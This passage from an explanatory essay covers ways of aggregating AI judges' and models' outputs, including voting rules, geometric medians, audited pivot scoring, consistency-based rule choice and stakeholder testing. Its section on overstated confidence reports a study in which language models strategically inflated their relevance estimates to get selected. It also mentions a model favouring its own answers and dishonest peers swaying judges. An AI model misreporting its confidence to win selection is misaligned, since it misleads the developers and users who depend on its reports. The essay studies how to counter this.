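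All these faults were artificial and affected each judge independently. If each of three judges fails 30 per cent of the time, at least two fail together in 22 per cent of cases, and the geometric median can't correct for two failures out of three. Real failures may coincide more often, because judges share weaknesses. The correlation between the judges' scores averaged 0.49 on two of the datasets and 0.71 on the third. If a misleading response fools two of the three judges, the geometric median will be close to their scores.

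The geometric median, unlike the mean, also isn't fully monotonic when there are several criteria. If three judges give (9, 5), (6, 6) and (1, 1), the geometric median is about (6.04, 5.85). If the first judge raises the first score from 9 to 10, the result becomes exactly (6, 6), so the combined first score falls slightly even though no judge lowered theirs.

### Models that gain by overstating their confidence

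A model can also distort the result by misreporting its confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using 200 web-search queries. For each query, six models reported how likely their contributions were to be relevant, and the procedure selected the two with the highest reports. The models reported confidence that was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the stated payoff rewarded selection than when the request was neutral. When a model could cross the cut-off for selection by exaggerating, it did so 95.8 per cent of the time.

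Adding a Brier score (the squared-error penalty described earlier) to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed the cut-off. A small exaggeration adds very little to a squared penalty and can be enough to get a contribution selected. If a model estimates that its contribution has a 60 per cent chance of being relevant and the cut-off is just below 70 per cent, reporting 70 per cent increases its average penalty by only 0.01. Exaggerating therefore raises its expected payoff if selection is worth 0.05.

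Zhou and colleagues' own method, audited pivot scoring, combines four payments. It takes back the value of being selected, charges each model for the harm its selection does to the others, pays it if a random audit finds its contribution relevant, and adds the Brier score. Let $q_i$ be the model's true belief, $r_j$ the others' reports and $x_j(a)$ the value of model $j$'s place under selection $a$. The model's expected payoff is then

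$$x_i(a)\,q_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j(a)\,r_j-H_i+\eta\,\bar S(r_i;q_i).$$

Here $H_i$ is the most the other models could have achieved without model $i$, $\bar S$ is model $i$'s expected Brier score, and $\eta$ is the weight on that score. Model $i$'s report can't change $H_i$. The system chooses the selection with the highest total reported value. If model $i$ reports $q_i$, that choice maximises the first two terms of its payoff. Reporting $q_i$ also maximises the Brier term, so the model does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

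The fall to 0.070 occurred under the plain Brier score. Zhou and colleagues didn't test audited pivot scoring on unaided models. In a separate test, a tool showed the models the expected payoff of each possible report. The average gap between a model's report and its earlier belief was 0.325 under the plain Brier score and 0.014 under audited pivot scoring. An older and simpler method, which only subtracts the value of selection and adds the Brier score, had a slightly smaller gap, 0.007. Audited pivot scoring's main advantage appeared when the payoff estimates contained errors. In one such test, 11.2 per cent of its reports changed the selection wrongly, compared with 18.6 per cent for the simpler method.

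The guarantee depends on the developer knowing exactly how much the models value being selected. When the developer's estimate was off by 5 per cent, audited pivot scoring reproduced the correct selection only 46.5 per cent of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover models that collude, and an audit needs a correct answer to check against. It isn't clear that a deployed model would care about such payments, since the experiments only described the payoffs to the models.

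### The procedures scored

In the table, "untested" means that none of the works discussed here measures or proves the property for that procedure.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Monotonicity | One faulty model | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.4%, against 78.7% for the best single model | Yes | Harmless if most of the others agree on the right answer | None with two answers, possible with more |
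| Ranked vote | Untested | Yes for Borda and minimax, no for instant runoff | Depends on the rule | High for Borda, lower for minimax |
| Averaged probabilities | Untested separately from debate | Yes, proved | Can overturn a lead of up to $2/N$ with $N$ equal weights | Overstated confidence can change the winner |
| Single judge | Better on logic than on knowledge, relative to consensus, in 2024 models | Untested | No protection if the judge is faulty | Dishonest peers can sway it |
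| Panel of judges, majority vote | Between 0.2 points above and 6.5 below the best judge | Yes | Harmless if most of the others agree on the right answer | None with two options, possible with more |
| Panel of judges, mean score | Better than the geometric median when errors are unbiased | Yes | Shifts the score by up to $1/N$ of the scale | Exaggeration pays |
| Panel of judges, geometric median | Better than the mean against some artificial faults | Fails slightly with several criteria | Limited effect with at least three judges | Not strategyproof, untested with model judges |
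| Debate, then majority vote | 83.7% | Yes for the final count, untested for the whole process | Untested | Untested |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so only those for majority voting and debate are directly comparable. The manipulability entries assume that a model is trying to make a particular answer win. Models may also favour their own answers without any such aim, as GPT-5 did in the voting experiments described earlier.

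A monotonic final count isn't enough for debate, because a model that starts with the right answer might argue for it so badly that the others reject it. A developer could test for this by replacing one model's wrong opening answer with the correct one, rerunning the debate, and counting how often the final answer gets worse. The developer would need to run each version several times, because models vary from run to run.

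## Choosing a procedure when the scores conflict

None of the procedures for combining models' answers is best on every property, and none of the methods for learning a reward is either, so a developer who has all the scores still has to choose. They can remove every procedure that another one beats on every property, set minimum scores, rank the properties by priority, or use a weighted sum of the scores. These approaches can pick different procedures from the same scores.

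### Four ways to use the same scores

Caiata and colleagues measured how often committee rules violate various properties, and their results show a conflict between the Condorcet property and three properties that protect minorities: Dummett's condition, local stability and solid coalitions. Solid coalitions requires a rule to give a seat to any option that at least $n/k$ of the $n$ voters rank first, where $k$ is the number of seats. A developer might score each rule on the Condorcet property and on the average of the three minority protections.

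Caiata and colleagues compared 14 existing rules and two sets of trained networks. Thirteen of these 16 do worse on both scores than some other candidate, so the developer can remove them without deciding which score matters more. These three remain:

| Rule | Condorcet violations | Average of the three proportionality properties |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on all 13 properties | 0.015 | 0.066 |
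| Borda | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.442 | 0.0003 |

More rules stay on the list as the developer counts more scores, because with enough scores almost every rule is best on at least one. For example, if strong Pareto efficiency becomes a third score, block voting (in which each voter approves as many options as there are seats) returns to the list, because it never violated that property.

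A required minimum sets an upper limit on each violation rate. If the limits are 0.20 for the Condorcet property and 0.05 for proportionality, only Borda passes. If the developer lowers the Condorcet limit to 0.10, no rule passes. Limits suit properties that a system must have even if that means doing worse on others, but a rule gains nothing by doing better than required.

With a priority order, the developer picks the rule that scores best on the most important property and uses the next property only to break ties. The developer would choose the network if the Condorcet property came first and the single transferable vote if proportionality did. Measured rates rarely tie exactly, so the second property almost never affects the choice. A rule that violated proportionality at a rate of 0.0004 would lose to the single transferable vote even if it never violated the Condorcet property. Treating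 differences within the sampling error as ties would prevent this.

A weighted sum lets a large advantage on one property make up for a small disadvantage on another. If the Condorcet property gets weight $w$ and proportionality gets the rest, Borda scores better than the single transferable vote when

$$0.125w+0.0437(1-w)<0.442w+0.0003(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is more than about 12 per cent. Put another way, Borda is better if a Condorcet violation is at least a seventh as bad as breaking all three proportionality properties at once. The network overtakes Borda at about 17 per cent, so Borda is the best of the three only between 12 and 17.

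These thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. Random committees violate the Condorcet property at a rate of 0.845 and the proportionality properties at an average rate of 0.332. If the developer divides each rule's rates by these figures to show how much better it does than chance, the weight at which Borda beats the single transferable vote rises from 12 to 26 per cent. The average also counts a violation of solid coalitions three times, because a committee that violates solid coalitions always violates Dummett's condition and local stability as well.

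The network's place in the table is the least certain, because similar networks did much worse than Borda on the small sample of real profiles.

### Applying the properties to each decision

A developer can apply the properties directly to each profile instead of choosing one existing rule for all profiles. Under Voting by Axioms, which Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed in 2023, the developer lists properties in order of priority. For each profile, the procedure finds the first property on the list that allows only one outcome and selects that outcome.

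Suppose the list is "elect the Condorcet winner if there is one" followed by "elect the Borda winner". In the earlier example with 21 voters, C is the Condorcet winner, so C wins. The seventeen ballots have no Condorcet winner, so the Borda winner, A, wins. This procedure is called Black's method. Combining the two steps creates a new rule, so a developer has to test its other properties separately. Holliday and colleagues found that it is much easier to manipulate than minimax.

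The developer could also pick, for each profile, the outcome that violates the fewest properties. Caiata and colleagues did this to produce training examples for their networks. With seven options there are at most 35 possible committees of a given size, so the search could also be used as a rule itself. Its violation rates are 0.036 for the Condorcet property and 0.025 for proportionality, both lower than Borda's. Among these four procedures, it would have the best weighted sum for any Condorcet weight between about 6 and 66 per cent.

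The search can't count violations of monotonicity or strategyproofness, because one profile and its outcome aren't enough to check them. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) explains why mixing such properties with ones that can be checked that way causes problems. It treats a decision as a combination of a profile, a rule and an outcome. Some requirements concern only the profile and the outcome, while others concern the rule.

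A chatbot that gets two kinds of question, medical and weapons, illustrates their argument. Ann wants it to answer medical questions and refuse weapons questions. Ben insists on a rule of always answering, and Cat on a rule of always refusing. Applying Ben's rule to a medical question satisfies Ann and Ben, and applying Cat's rule to a weapons question satisfies Ann and Cat. Choosing the more popular rule each time therefore seems to satisfy two people out of three.

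But a chatbot that does this answers medical questions and refuses weapons questions, a rule that only Ann accepts. Always answering would do better, since it satisfies two people on medical questions and one on weapons questions. Telling Ben after a medical question that the chatbot had applied his rule would also mislead him, because he would expect it to answer weapons questions too.

Abramowitz and Mattei call the underlying problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. A system can produce the outcomes that a requirement specifies and still violate the requirement if it is partly about the rule. The paradox can't occur when every requirement is only about profiles and outcomes.

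### Mixing two procedures

A developer can also combine two procedures by choosing between them at random. In *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), Mennle and Seuken use such mixtures to study the trade-off between manipulability and some other goal. They score each mechanism on two measures. Manipulability is the most that anyone can gain by misreporting, and deficit is how far the mechanism falls short of the best possible result on the other goal. Random dictatorship can't be manipulated but usually has a deficit, while a rule that always achieves the other goal is usually manipulable.

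Suppose the developer uses mechanism $\psi$ with probability $\beta$ and mechanism $\varphi$ otherwise. The expected gain from any particular lie is the weighted average of its gains under the two mechanisms. The largest possible gain $g$ therefore satisfies

$$g(\text{mixture})\leq(1-\beta)\,g(\varphi)+\beta\,g(\psi),$$

and the same is true of the deficit.

Suppose the goal on the seventeen ballots is to elect a winner with as many Borda points as possible. Borda elects A, with 19 points, but an annotator can gain up to 0.25 by lying. Under random dictatorship, no annotator can gain by lying, but the winner averages 17.2 points, a deficit of 1.8. If a coin toss decides between the two procedures, the largest gain from lying is 0.125 and the average deficit is 0.9. A pass/fail table would not show that the coin toss reduces the gain from lying, because the mixture and Borda both fail strategyproofness.

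The Pareto frontier is the lowest deficit that any mechanism can achieve at each level of manipulability. The first unit of manipulability that a developer accepts reduces the deficit the most, because mechanisms can be mixed. If a later unit reduced it more, a mixture of the mechanisms at either end would have a lower deficit than the one in between. Mennle and Seuken show that the whole frontier consists of optimal mechanisms at certain levels of manipulability and mixtures of neighbouring ones, so a developer only needs to find those optimal mechanisms to draw it.

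A developer who can't tolerate any manipulability should therefore check how much they would gain by allowing a very small amount. But a mixture only improves averages. Each user gets the result of one procedure or the other, so a 50/50 mixture with random dictatorship still has half of random dictatorship's chance of returning an extreme annotator's favourite response.

### Choosing the rule that gives the most consistent results

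Weights and minimums require a developer to say how much each property matters. Berker and colleagues instead let the ballots choose the rule. Their method, aggregation by consistency, has four steps:

1. List the rules that would be acceptable.
2. Split the evaluators at random into two groups.
3. Run every rule on each group separately and measure how much its two rankings differ.
4. Repeat with new splits and choose the rule with the smallest average difference.

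The difference between two rankings is one point for each pair of options they put in opposite orders, plus half a point for each pair that either ranking ties. Without the penalty for ties, a rule that always tied every option would look perfectly consistent.

Suppose 300 annotators divide evenly among the rankings ABC, ACB and BCA, and we split them into two groups to compare plurality, which ranks options by most first places, with veto, which ranks them by fewest last places. A has 200 first places, B has 100 and C has none, so under plurality both groups almost always return the ranking ABC. But each option has exactly 100 last places. If A has fewer last places than B in one group, it must have more in the other, so under veto the two groups never agree on the order of any pair. The method therefore chooses plurality.

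Berker and colleagues argue that this suits RLHF because a developer hires only a small sample of the people a model will affect. If another sample of equally suitable annotators would have produced a very different model, the result depends partly on who happened to be hired.

#### What the method guarantees

The method has reversal symmetry, meaning that if every ballot is turned upside down, it picks the reverse of the rule it picked before (veto instead of plurality, for example). If only the first places carry information because the rest of each ballot is shuffled evenly, the method picks plurality, given enough ballots. A method that picks the rule that makes voters happiest can't single out plurality here, because every scoring rule returns the same ranking on such ballots and so makes voters equally happy.

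The method also works well with required minimums. If every rule on the list is Condorcet consistent, so is the procedure, because whichever rule it picks will elect the Condorcet winner. The same is true of pairwise majority consistency and any other property that a tester can check on one profile at a time.

Monotonicity doesn't carry over in this way, as the earlier example showed. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters alike and has reversal symmetry, including their own, can guarantee a monotonic result whenever all the candidate rules are monotonic.

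Their other impossibility result concerns combining groups of voters. If a method treats voters alike, has reversal symmetry, and picks plurality on shuffled ballots, it cannot always pick plurality for two groups together when it picks plurality for each separately. In the proof, only the first places matter in each group, but the two groups together contain every ranking equally often. Reversing all the combined ballots gives the same collection of ballots, so reversal symmetry forces the method to treat plurality and veto alike.

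Deciding whether any scoring rule gives identical rankings for a particular split is NP-hard, but a program can test each rule when the list is short. Berker and colleagues mostly used only ten random splits.

#### Why consistency isn't correctness

A rule that always returns the same ranking is perfectly consistent but useless. Berker and colleagues exclude it by accepting only rules that treat all options and all evaluators alike. They compare their method to choosing the estimator with the least variance among those that are right on average. But equal treatment doesn't make a rule right on average. If most annotators prefer long answers regardless of quality, both groups will share that preference, and a rule that reproduces it will look very consistent.

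Consistency also does little to help resolve disputes over values. In the earlier 60/40 example, Borda puts B first, while following the head-to-head majorities puts A first. With 1,000 annotators, each rule almost always produces the same ranking from both halves of the annotators, so the test barely distinguishes the two rules.

There is some evidence that consistency tracks accuracy when a right answer exists. Berker and colleagues simulated noisy rankings of 100 items with a known true order. Under both noise models they tried, the most consistent rule also produced the ranking closest to the true order. The simulations did not include a bias shared by all evaluators.

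They also applied the method to scores that astronomers had given to 119 proposals for telescope time. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means opposite ones, the two halves' rankings differed by 0.364 when each proposal got its mean score, 0.371 with the median and 0.444 with the minimum. If reward scores behaved the same way, a developer who cared only about consistency would reject the minimum, even though taking the lowest score can protect against a reward model that overrates a dangerous response.

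The method also takes the ballots as given, but annotators who know their ballots will choose the rule could vote strategically. Berker and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Training a rule to have several properties

If no existing rule has a good enough mix of scores, a developer can train a new one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes two main ways to build a property into a trained rule, with examples mostly from auctions. The developer can penalise violations during training, or use a network whose structure makes them impossible.

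For strategyproofness, the usual penalty is regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. If $u_i$ is participant $i$'s utility, $v_i$ their true preferences and $v_{-i}$ everyone else's reports, then

$$\text{regret}_i=\max_{\hat v_i}u_i(\hat v_i,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i}).$$

Training requires a search for the best lie $\hat v_i$, and a weak search makes the rule look safer than it is. In the earlier instant-runoff example, only two of the five false ballots help an annotator who ranks B,C,A, so a search that tried only the other three would give a regret of zero.

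In an auction, bids can take any value, so a program can't try them all. It usually starts from one false bid and improves it in small steps, so it can miss a much better false bid far from where it started. Longer searches from more starting points find more violations but take more computation, and they still test only the kinds of false bid that the search can reach.

Building the property into the network avoids this search. For example, a network whose structure gives the same result whatever the order of the participants can't favour anyone by name. For some auctions, a network can compute its allocations and prices from a convex function, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. But this rules out many mechanisms, and the guarantee holds only if bidders value things as the model assumes.

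A developer may also try to certify a finished network by proving that no lie could raise a participant's utility by more than a small amount. The proof has to cover every possible combination of true preferences and reports, not a sample. According to the survey, researchers have done this only in restricted settings. For most trained rules, then, low measured regret is evidence about the lies the testers tried, and the rule may do worse when participants change or search harder for a lie that benefits them.

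### Who sets the weights

People can disagree about the weights as much as about the responses. Suppose three members of a panel comparing committee rules want to give the Condorcet property weights of 5, 15 and 40 per cent. The panel would choose the network if it used the mean of these weights, 20 per cent, but Borda if it used the median, 15 per cent. It therefore needs a way to combine its members' weights before it can choose a committee rule, and the members could disagree about that too.

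The person who wants 15 per cent also has a reason to lie if the panel takes the mean. Reporting 0 would lower the mean to 15 per cent and select Borda, that person's favourite. Taking the median removes that reason, as it did for other single-peaked preferences. With three or more scores, the weights no longer lie on a line, and taking the median generally no longer removes the reason to lie.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) recommend median-based procedures for a similar problem. They want the people affected by an AI system to agree, before anyone builds it, on the measures it must pass and their thresholds. Choosing a few measures from a longer list resembles electing a committee, so rules for electing committees could help with that choice. They know of no work on choosing the measures and thresholds together.

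They also point out that some groups may deserve more influence than others at particular stages of development. They call these meta-governance questions and suggest settling them democratically, for example through a council with expert advisers. But someone would still have to choose the council's members and voting rule.

Asking people to vote on the rule doesn't end the regress either. Berker and colleagues cite studies in which voters preferred the rules that helped their own candidates, and note that even voting theorists disagree about the best rule. Where to stop can't be determined mathematically, but a developer can at least fix and publish the weights before seeing the scores, so that nobody can choose them to make a favoured procedure win.

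### Scoring the deployed system

A well-chosen rule is only one part of an AI system, and the whole system may lack a property that each part has. In a single majority vote between two options, no group can gain by lying. But suppose a system holds a majority vote between responses A and B, and then another between the winner and C. With honest votes on the seventeen ballots, A beats B by 11 to 6 and then loses to C by 9 to 8. If three of the six annotators who rank A,B,C vote for B in the first vote instead, B beats A by 9 to 8 and then beats C by 12 to 5. Those three get their second choice instead of their last, so the two-vote procedure can be manipulated even though neither vote can be on its own.

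A trained language model may likewise lack properties that its reward model has.

Bachmann and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as a social choice function. For a user's prompt $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1,\dots,P_n$ of $n$ stakeholders, the system's output is

$$Y=f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n).$$

The stakeholders are everyone the system affects, apart from the company that controls it. For a chatbot that advises school pupils on university courses, they might include education authorities, parents' associations and the universities. Their preferences could be instructions in plain language, such as a request to mention scholarships. A tester can apply the model without knowing how the system uses these preferences internally.

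Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often the system violates each property. Participation, for example, means that stating a preference never gives a stakeholder a worse result than staying silent. A tester can run the system on many prompts with and without one stakeholder's preferences, and count how often that stakeholder prefers the output produced without them. Testing Pareto efficiency is harder because a system has far too many possible outputs to compare. They suggest comparing the output with what the system produces without any stakeholder preferences. If everyone prefers that version, collecting their preferences has made the result worse.

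They haven't run these tests, which would need repeated runs. If stakeholders' preferences enter through training data, the tests would also need retraining with each stakeholder's data left out in turn. Stakeholders can't judge thousands of outputs themselves, so a reward model or another AI system will often have to predict which output each would prefer, and its mistakes will affect the scores.

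A system that ignores its stakeholders would also pass both tests, apart from random variation, because its output would be the same with or without their preferences. Bachmann and colleagues similarly point out that a system can meet anonymity, the requirement to treat all stakeholders equally, by ignoring everyone. A tester should therefore also measure how often the output changes when stakeholders' preferences change, and whether it moves in the direction they asked for.
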